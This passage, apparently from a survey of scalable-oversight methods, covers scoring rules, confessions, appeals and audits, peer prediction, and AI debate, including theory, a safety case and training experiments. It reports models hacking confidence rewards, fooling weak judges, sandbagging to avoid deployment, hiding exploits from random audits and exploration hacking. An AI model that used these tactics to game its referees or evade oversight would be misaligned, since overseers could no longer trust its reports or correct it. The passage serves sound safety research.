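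Each method had only one training run, so some of the differences between them may be luck. The controller's final estimates for its eight tables were nearly equal, ranging from 0.260 to 0.278, with the default table third. So if the adaptive method really is better, the benefit probably came from switching between tables rather than finding a good one. The controller could judge its tables only because the researchers had reliable tests for every task. Agarwal and colleagues say their method does not solve the problem of getting such supervision.

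### Paying for honest probabilities

An audit is meant to uncover something the policy already has some information about, such as whether its program is likely to work. Another kind of payoff rule is meant to get the policy to report that information.

The simplest case is a probability. A model gives an answer and states its confidence c that the answer is correct. The Brier score is the squared difference between c and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As a reward it has a minus sign, so the best possible score is 0. If the answer is in fact correct with probability p, the expected reward is

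−[p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on c, and it is highest when c = p. A model with a 70 percent chance of being right has an expected score of −0.21 if it reports 0.7, −0.25 if it reports 0.9 and −0.30 if it reports 1. A rule under which the true probability is always the best report is called a proper scoring rule.

The second term leaves a loophole. It is lowest when p is one half and rises to zero when p is 0 or 1, so the rule favours answers whose correctness is easy to predict. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports a confidence close to 0 loses almost nothing, so it scores higher than an honest model with a 70 percent chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this behaviour confidence reward hacking.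 The behaviour includes abstaining with low confidence if the referee counts an abstention as wrong.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) closes the loophole by adding 1 to the reward when the answer is correct. With an honest report, the expected reward becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model should choose the answer most likely to be right and then report how likely that is. But if the Brier part counts double, the expected reward is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever it would probably be wrong anyway.

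Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid this. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The rewards favor both honesty and effort if two conditions hold. First, a small increase in confidence from any c must raise f and lower g in the ratio 1 − c to c, so that the expected gain and loss cancel exactly when c is the true probability of being correct. Second, even at the lowest confidence, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one.

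Apart from fixed bonuses, every reward that meets the two conditions is a weighted combination of simple quizzes. Each quiz gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for passing and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, and the value of t differs between quizzes. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so it is worth answering only if you are more than 75 percent sure. Stating a confidence of c is equivalent to answering all the quizzes with t below c.

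The loophole also matters in practice. Tan and colleagues trained language models on questions from standard reasoning and mathematics collections, and report that models learned to hack the confidence reward on some questions under the faulty rules, while the sound rules resisted hacking. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) instead scores only the model's confidence in an answer it has already given. This reward cannot directly favour a worse answer, but it also gives the model no incentive to find a better one.

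All these proofs assume that reports are scored against the truth. If they are scored against a referee's verdict instead, the same algebra shows that the best report is the probability that the referee will approve. Suppose a referee accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. A model that has an even chance of being right should then report 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If it has found an exploit that the referee always accepts, it should report 1. With this scoring, the combined reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* would be highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be approved and accurately reports the probability of approval.

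This limit is serious, but how much it matters depends on the task. When a referee grades arithmetic with a correct answer key, approval and truth are the same. On tasks where approval and truth differ, a proper scoring rule preserves the referee's errors.

### Confessions

OpenAI has tested a method in which a model reports on its own answers. Four of its researchers describe it in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026). After the model answers, it is asked for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the objectives a good answer should have met, explains whether and why its answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge scores the confession only for honesty. The model keeps the reward for its original answer, even if it confesses to having cheated to get it.

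The incentive to confess depends on the amnesty. Suppose a model gets 1 for an exploit that the tests accepted and another 1 if the judge accepts its report about what it did. The judge always accepts a true confession and believes a false denial half the time. With the amnesty, confessing brings 2 in total and denying brings 1.5 on average. If confessing meant losing the first reward, it would bring only 1, and a model trained on the total would learn to deny. Designers also have to keep the confession reward from influencing the answer. Otherwise, a model could learn to misbehave in ways that are easy to confess so that it has something to report.

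Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to satisfy the confession judge, even if the judge can be fooled. In their example, a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the reward model, so cheating earns more reward on average. A false denial may also fool the confession judge half the time, but the model can instead confess and point to the line of code that cheats the tests. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more than lying. The judge therefore only has to be more likely to accept a true confession than a false denial, which is a much weaker requirement than finding the exploit unaided.

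One experiment tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, for example alternating between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and the judge became less and less accurate at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge also graded the model's confessions. The confessions became more accurate throughout training and ended close to 100 percent accuracy, because the judge could check a failure once the confession had pointed it out.

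Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training on tests of several other kinds of misbehaviour. Training made models that had misbehaved more likely to admit that this had caused them to fail an objective, and changed little when they had not misbehaved. Results seemed to get worse on one test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model had been told that a score above 50 percent would prevent its deployment. The model often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay under the limit.

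An independent reproduction on a model with about 8 billion parameters also found that confessions became more honest with training. They stayed honest under instructions that discouraged honesty, except under explicit jailbreaks, which are prompts written to override the model's training.

A fallible referee is less of a problem for confessions than for bare probabilities, because confessions change what the referee has to check. But this advantage depends on the policy knowing that it did something wrong. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they misbehaved on purpose. If the policy and the judge share a misunderstanding of the task, the policy will report success and the judge will reward the report. A confession can also miss a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

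Confessions also leave the reward for an exploit unchanged, so the objective is no closer to being ungameable by any of the three standards. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the method reports misalignment but doesn't prevent it. Confessions do give the designers information they can use to repair the task or the tests.

### Appeals, paired reports and random audits

A system that cheats because its task is impossible can confess only afterward. Some designers would therefore add a right of appeal, which lets the system stop before cheating and report that the task or the referee is broken. They cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. By their account, files that the agents needed were missing from the start, and the agents had no legitimate way to report this.

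In the most detailed proposal of this kind, an appeal must include either evidence that a referee can check, such as proof of a missing file, or a precise question whose answer would make the task possible. A referee that takes little compute decides the clear cases and passes the others up a chain of more capable referees, with a person at the end. If the appeal succeeds, the designers discard the attempt and start again. The policy also states the probability that its appeal will succeed and receives a Brier score for that forecast, which removes the incentive to exaggerate.

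The scoring rule has the same loophole as before, because a baseless appeal with a stated probability of 0 gets a perfect Brier score. The rule discourages false confidence but not pointless appeals. A separate penalty for failed appeals would fix this. If a successful appeal earns 1 point and a failed one loses 3, appealing raises the expected score only when the chance of success is above 75 percent, as in the quiz.

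If the penalty for appealing were too high, the policy would learn never to appeal, so the proposal includes two checks. The designers sometimes make the policy start an appeal at a random moment, and penalise it if it rates an appeal it had not chosen to make as likely to succeed. They also plant tasks they know are impossible. These tasks are not enough alone, because the policy may learn to recognise them and appeal only on those.

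The same proposal pairs confessions with a separate report from the referee, and neither side sees the other's report. Each side estimates the probability that a more capable second referee will uphold its findings and the probability that the other side has found the same thing. A confession that reports an exploit and predicts that the referee missed it would be particularly valuable, because it would show the designers what the referee fails to detect. The next step depends on whether the two reports agree.

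| | Confession reports an exploit | Confession reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **Referee reports an exploit** | Second referee checks that the two match; the policy loses reward for the answer | Second referee investigates; if the exploit is real, the confession loses reward |
| **Referee reports none** | Second referee investigates; if the exploit is real, the first referee loses reward | Answer passes, but the second referee audits a small random share |

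The dangerous case is the lower right cell, where the policy has fooled the referee with an exploit and not reported it. Random audits are the only defence there, and they can be weak. Suppose 100,000 answers reach that cell, 100 of them contain an exploit, and the second referee audits 1 percent. On average it will examine one exploit, and training will reward the other 99. If the policy has no honest way to score, making exploits unprofitable would require a penalty for the one that is caught of 99 times the reward for each one that is missed. This is an extreme case of Becker's exchange of rare checks for severe punishment. Random audits may be more useful as a source of information, since even one exposed exploit can lead the designers to fix a whole class of tasks, and a referee can learn to look for it.

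Nobody appears to have tested the full scheme in training. Its proponents accept that it depends on the second referee being right. Appeals succeed when that referee upholds them, and confessions and reports earn reward when it agrees with them. The scheme gives the second referee more computing power, more evidence and easier questions, all of which should reduce mistakes, but they don't help with a mistake that every level of the chain would make. A well-trained policy will predict such a mistake and report to match it.

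### Scoring answers against each other

Peer prediction is meant to elicit honest answers without a referee who knows the truth. It rewards an answer for helping to predict other people's answers, on the theory that honest, informative answers reveal more about the world and therefore about what others will say. Economists developed the method for surveys and crowdsourcing, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

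Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called an expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the later estimate minus the logarithm of the earlier one. If the first estimate is 0.25, the score is about 0.69 when the estimate rises to 0.5, 0 when it stays the same, and about −0.69 when it falls to 0.125. The procedure repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert. The experts' own predictions are scored with a proper scoring rule, which rewards them for reporting their real estimates.

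Qiu and colleagues use a known theorem about this rule. If all participants and experts agree on how the participants' answers are related (for example, how likely one is to say yes if another does), then honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff.

Other equilibria can give the same payoff as honest reporting, because the rule rewards the use of a shared code, whether or not that code is honest. Suppose every participant says yes when it means no and no when it means yes, and the experts expect this. Each answer predicts the others as well as before, so all the scores stay the same. If only one participant started telling the truth, it would mislead the experts and lose.

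Even the honest equilibrium does not guarantee truth, because "honest" in the theorem means that a participant reports the answer it actually arrived at. If the participants all learned the same misconception from similar training data, repeating it is honest and predicts the others' answers well. Peer prediction therefore rewards agreement with one's peers, as the experts interpret it, instead of agreement with a final referee.

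Real models don't all share the same expectations, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows for differences. If the participants' and experts' expectations are independent draws from one population and don't differ too widely, honest reporting is approximately an equilibrium for large enough groups. The groups may have to be very large. Take a multiple-choice question with four options and moderate disagreement (a value of 2 for the sum of the theorem's two measures of variability). By the theorem's formula, about 1,470 participants and as many experts are enough to be 95 percent certain that no one can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Smaller groups may work too, but the proof doesn't cover them.

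The experiments used far smaller groups and still gave encouraging results. For training, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as participants. They ranked the answers by peer-prediction score and trained on about 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost through earlier malicious training, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Training on an ordinary model judge's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

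The same study also compared peer prediction with an ordinary judge as ways of telling honest models from deceptive ones. When the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, the judge did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap between the participants and the expert grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert. This is unusual, because most referees become less reliable as the policy outgrows them.

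This result is weaker evidence about gaming than it may seem. The model was trained on answers that the participants had already written, so it could not try new answers, see how they scored and search for ones that exploit the expert. A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning does this constantly. Copies of one model should also find it easier than strangers to settle on a shared code.

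## Debate before a judge: the game and its proofs

Peer prediction rewards models for giving answers that help to predict one another's. Debate sets two models against each other and rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Their game has five steps:

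1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

After training, developers can stop at step 2 and use the answer without running the debate.

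In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can add nothing that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska. A debate therefore follows a single line of argument instead of covering everything relevant to the question.

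The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, self-play can get close to such an equilibrium, and the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained without debate. They regard the claim as empirical and think it may be true in some settings and false in others.

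### What a limited judge can decide

To study which questions a weak judge could answer in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions such a program can answer alone form the class P. If an AI system can propose a solution for the program to check, the two together can answer any question in the class NP, which includes P.

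Suppose that in a debate Alice makes one statement, x, and Bob makes one reply, y. If both play their best, Alice wins if there is some x for which the judge favours her whatever y Bob chooses. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula.

If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. The proof is short because a standard theorem turns every PSPACE problem into an alternating formula of this kind, with a polynomial-time check at the end.

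Counting prime numbers shows how a debate narrows a large claim to a small one. Suppose Alice says there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually 6. In each round she must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her count for that range. Bob then picks the half he disputes.

| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
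|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 for 1–8, 3 for 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 for 9–12, 2 for 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 for 13–14, 1 for 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing by 3. If a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, so Bob always has a half to dispute. If Alice had told the truth throughout, every half would have had a correct count, and Bob would have lost. The judge only has to do four additions and check one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 rounds.

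The judge doesn't have to read the whole exchange. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation built from simple logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that step's number, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a calculation with about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits. More generally, any question that a debate of polynomial length can decide can also be decided by a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the input's length. Counting bits leaves out the time a person might need to understand the disputed step.

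Irving and colleagues present the complexity results as analogies and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob could find the false count because he knew the true count for every range. With numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, he couldn't practically compute those counts.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report fixing several problems by changing the rules of debates in which people played both the judge and the debaters. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, they introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. The copy's answers expose any change of meaning.

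But they found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. Such an argument has a few fatal flaws among a very large number of steps, and neither debater knows where the flaws are, even though both may know that the conclusion is false.

Suppose, for example, that N is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test can show that N is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that N is prime. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and says of each that it contains no factor of N. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but nobody knows an efficient way to tell which. If he guesses, and keeps guessing as Alice splits the range again, he will almost certainly end up at a number that doesn't divide N, and the judge will find that Alice's statement about it is correct.

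In this debate, it is easy to tell a lie that neither player can refute. Changing the burden of proof doesn't help. If Alice wins unless Bob finds the flaw, false arguments like this one succeed. If Bob can win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere, he can also defeat true arguments of similar length. Spot checks would usually miss such a rare flaw, just as random audits miss rare exploits.

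Barnes and Christiano don't think factoring would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard while the proof behind the primality test is easy to check. The failure to find an error therefore means much less in Alice's case. They were more worried that they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying and saw no reliable way to tell these from honest ones. To construct one, a debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the desired answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. The debater defends the subclaim, assumes it in support of the answer, and repeats the process many times, until they are either defending something true or have assumed enough falsehoods to support almost anything.

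The problem matters because experts often know something is true through concepts and intuitions they gained from experience, but can't prove it to a layperson in simple steps. A trained model may be in the same position, and its intuitions may not help it find the flaw in an argument with a completely different structure.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters with limited computing power can establish far less than PSPACE. Such debaters can still be trusted on arguments small enough for a search to find any flaw, and on arguments that are wrong only if many steps are wrong. The two main fixes since then each rely on one of these kinds of argument. Doubly-efficient debate requires the debater to write out the whole argument, and prover-estimator debate requires arguments that can survive small errors.

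### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a task that a person could check step by step, but only at great expense. Its example is a language model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read every draft during training would be far too expensive.

Their model treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. Complexity theorists have proved that a single untrusted system can prove any PSPACE claim to a polynomial-time checker, but only if the task has an exact mathematical definition. This result fails when the task involves queries to an oracle. Their design needs two debaters because competition between two systems overcomes this limitation.

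In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, including the answer she expects a person to give wherever human judgement is needed. Bob reads all of it and may name one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the reasoning takes T steps, an honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. An obfuscated argument fails because Bob can check all of it with about as much computation as Alice used to write it.

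Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for judgements on which people may disagree. Suppose Alice is combining the published studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out as flawed. She must state the probability that a human rater would agree, say 75 percent. If Bob challenges her, raters consider the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent.

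This version needs a further condition, because many small errors can add up. If a plan works only when 1,000 independent judgements all come out in its favour, lowering the chance of each from 100 to 99.9 percent lowers the plan's chance of success to 37 percent. The theorem therefore assumes that if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K × δ. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the task. Even when K is 1, though, the judge in the published protocol samples the disputed judgement about 20 million times. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, because the proof only has to show that some constant number is enough.

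The greatest limitation is the need for a complete written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version people can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own reasoning is short. For example, if the length of the checkable version is the cube of the length of the system's version, 1,000 steps become a billion. A debate about such a question can explore only a small part of the argument, which makes obfuscation possible again.

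Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when people are reliably wrong about some questions. Their model includes random disagreement among raters, but a misconception that raters share would become part of the oracle, and both debaters would learn to predict it.

### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to splitting a question into parts but changes Bob's task. He now only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the flaw, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

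The game begins with a yes-or-no question. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the correct answer is yes. Each round then runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
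3. A program draws one combination according to Bob's probabilities and works out whether it would make the current claim true.
4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's estimates. The game is zero-sum, so Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

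Alice's reward in round k is

r^k × a × (m − p).

Here a is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. The value of m is 1 if the drawn combination makes the claim true and 0 if not, and p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim. The rounds count down from d to 0, and r is below 1, so later rounds carry more weight. Alice also gets an opening reward of r^(d+1) if a yes or no drawn from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

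The following example uses d = 1 and r = 1/2. The claim and its three subclaims are all true, and any two of the subclaims would establish the claim. Alice is honest and always picks the subclaim on which Bob is most wrong.

| Bob's estimates | Opening reward | Reward for inconsistency | Reward from the human check | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
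| 20% for the claim, then estimates that fit | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 20% for the claim, then honest | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |

In the second row, Bob can make his 20 percent estimate consistent only by giving at least one subclaim a probability of 47 percent or less. A human checks that subclaim and finds it true, so Bob is penalized for the difference between his probability and the result. In the third row, he avoids this penalty by answering honestly about the subclaims, but those answers contradict his first estimate. His penalty is smallest when he is honest from the start.

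Suppose Alice claims that the composite number N is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and states, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. One of these statements is false, but neither player knows which. Bob gives her claim a probability of 0 and says that exactly one of the ten statements is false, with an equal chance for each. Each statement then has a 90 percent chance of being true, which is consistent with the 0 he gave her claim. If Alice picks one and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so Bob has defeated her argument without finding the factor.

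### Stability and provability

Bob could make the same estimates against an honest argument. Suppose the claim is true but depends on all ten subclaims, and Bob again says that exactly one is false. Alice knows that all ten are true, but she gains only 0.1 whichever she picks. With the weights from the table, an honest prover should get 0.25. The rewards for this correct argument are much like those for an obfuscated one.

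Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out this case with a condition called ρ-stability. It requires that if each subclaim's truth value changes with probability at most ε, the main claim's truth value changes with probability at most ρ × ε. The argument that needs any two of its three subclaims to be true satisfies this with ρ = 2, while the argument that needs all ten requires ρ = 10. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that a majority do is stable with ρ = 4. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ.

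The other condition, provability, requires that some strategy available to Alice correctly answer the main question and every subclaim for nearly all the questions in training. Knowing the conclusion by intuition isn't enough if she can't also answer the subclaims.

An honest Alice needs both conditions to win, but Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice without either. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. This failure is safe, but it excludes many mathematical proofs, in which one bad step invalidates the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checkable proofs for such mathematical claims and debate for more empirical ones.

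An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found the error and corrected it by using the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful. Not every protocol requires equal ability, since the honest player in doubly-efficient debate can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power, but every protocol still needs an honest player. Chen and colleagues instead let a single system prove its result without an opponent if the result is stable, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it changed. If that share is 1 percent, their most efficient protocol for such cases needs on the order of 100 human checks, provided the system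 lacks the computing power to break the cryptography involved. They also cite a proof that no single-system protocol can work for every task, since someone has to check every judgement when the result depends on all of them being right.

### What the equilibrium result guarantees

The main theorem about prover-estimator debate gives a lower and an upper bound on Alice's average reward. If both conditions hold, an honest Alice can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, so wrong answers reduce her reward.

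Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if training gets close enough to any Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first, she answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, where ε is a target the designer chooses. Alice has to commit first because the proof builds Bob's strategy out of repeated calls to hers.

The theorem can require high precision. With ρ = 2, d = 10 and ε = 0.01, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/2,048, while the reward in the last round can be as high as 1. The theorem then guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95 percent of questions, but only if neither player can gain more than about 5 millionths by changing strategy and each condition fails on at most about 5 questions in a million.

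Bob may also need to be very large, since the theorem's bound on his size grows with 8^q, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, and with the square of the precision required. This is an upper limit, so a much smaller Bob may be enough. The proof also doesn't explain how to train him. It constructs his estimates by repeatedly correcting any error that Alice could exploit, but each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend making several training updates to Bob for every update to Alice, so that he stays close to his best reply.

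The guarantee also holds only on average over the questions used in training. A judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate, and Alice may be consistently wrong about a rare kind of question.

All these theorems concern best play, so they address the equilibrium standard. They don't establish the strict standard, which forbids any change of policy that raises the reward and lowers the true return. Suppose Bob has learned to spot wrong counts of primes only among numbers below 1,000. If Alice can't yet count correctly, she earns more reward by switching from a small error below 1,000 to a large one above it. Bob's best reply would punish both errors, but he hasn't learned it yet.

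The efficiency results are partly relevant to the practical standard, which requires exploiting the objective to be harder than doing the task. They limit how much work an honest debater needs to do to defeat a false argument. But the proofs assume that human judgement is correct, so they don't show how hard it is to find a falsehood that human judges believe.

### What a safety case needs beyond the proofs

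Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research for the company that built it, inside a data centre with no outside connection. The agent might work for 12 hours and return something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research.

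The planned case relied on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished. A correct theorem would show that good play leads to the same answers as having judges examine every possible line of argument, which would take vastly more work. The developer would still have to show that this longer process finds the truth. It may not, because some truths may be impossible to defend by breaking them into parts, and some falsehoods may be easy to defend, for example if a word changes meaning between subclaims. Prover-estimator debate lacks the cross-examination that would expose such a change in meaning.

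The judge's errors must also stay within limits. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training, but debaters can learn to exploit a consistent bias. Since human judgement is expensive, a model would usually imitate the human judge, which adds a second source of error. Developers can test judges on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but judges who do well on those may do worse on questions nobody can check. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

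Training must also get near the equilibrium the theorem describes. A reward that stops rising suggests that neither debater can improve by a small change, but a very different strategy might still do better. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that ordinary training can find the right equilibrium in a reasonable time, and adversarial training often fails to converge.

Training can only reinforce behaviour that occurs, so a capable model might prevent it from finding better strategies by deliberately never trying them. This is called exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never use a certain kind of counterargument, so training could not reinforce it even if it would win. The safety case therefore needs evidence that neither debater is passing up a large reward. One idea is to train Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If her reward hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues would count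 this as evidence against exploration hacking. They say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this kind, and call this a major gap.

A system that seems honest in training might behave differently in use, because its tasks have changed or because it was never honest. The developers would therefore keep training it, using debates to assess its answers and actions and regularly updating it with the same reward. A separate copy, trained as a checker, would also debate the final paper several times, and the developers would use the paper only if it passed every time. If each debate independently had a 10 percent chance of missing a false result, three debates would all miss it only once in a thousand cases. But if the paper exploits a bias in the judge, all three may miss the error.

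Continued training corrects errors only after they have happened, so it needs a setting where a few errors can't cause a disaster. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions between resets and an average of 0.5 percent of them, or 10, are bad. If serious sabotage takes at least 40 bad actions, this average doesn't rule it out, because an agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took 100 bad actions in the tenth would have the same average. The developer therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run and evidence that the agent can't coordinate its errors across runs.

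Buhl and colleagues think their argument isn't strong with current techniques, and it doesn't cover settings where a single mistake could be catastrophic. For those settings, they suggest using debate to assess possible actions before the system takes one. This would lead to fewer bad actions, but they don't expect it to be enough by itself.

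## Debate in training: what the experiments found

The theorems about debate describe ideal players, and most early experiments involved no training. Researchers had people or models argue for different answers, showed the exchange to a judge and counted how often the judge chose correctly. They usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In several studies from 2023 and 2024, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this advantage weakens when the judge can read the story too. Some of the advantage therefore probably came from the debaters' quotations, not from closer scrutiny of their arguments.

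Some researchers also worked on training the debaters. Anthropic (2023) described an approach in which a model debates copies of itself before a judge trained on questions with known answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate as training made debaters better at winning. The debates were again about a story that the judge saw only in quotations. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers, explains that they trained the judge as well because an AI judge in earlier work had believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time, which made consultancy look unusually weak.

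The researchers assigned these debaters answers to defend, and half of those answers were wrong. The experiment could show that debate helps a judge, but not whether a model rewarded by such a judge starts giving better answers of its own.

### Training against a judge, with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed and could solve about 67 percent of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level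 and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

The researchers compared a single-player version with a debate version and withheld the answer key from both. In the single-player version, a player called Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic called Bob read her solution and argued against it before the judge read both texts. A third version replaced the judge with the answer key to estimate how well the policy could do with a perfect judge.

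One model learned to play both Alice and Bob, with separate instructions for each role. Each player could reason privately before writing, and the judge and the opponent saw only the final text. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share, so if six of the eight votes went to Alice, she got 0.75 and he got 0.25. The two rewards always added up to 1, so the players had the same incentives as in a zero-sum game.

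In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as he can whatever the facts. On this view, Bob is allowed to lie as long as his attacks improve Alice's first answer, because the developers will keep only that answer.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | 3 |
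| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.74% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.30% | 1 |

The critic therefore closed a little under half of the gap between an ordinary judge and a perfect referee:

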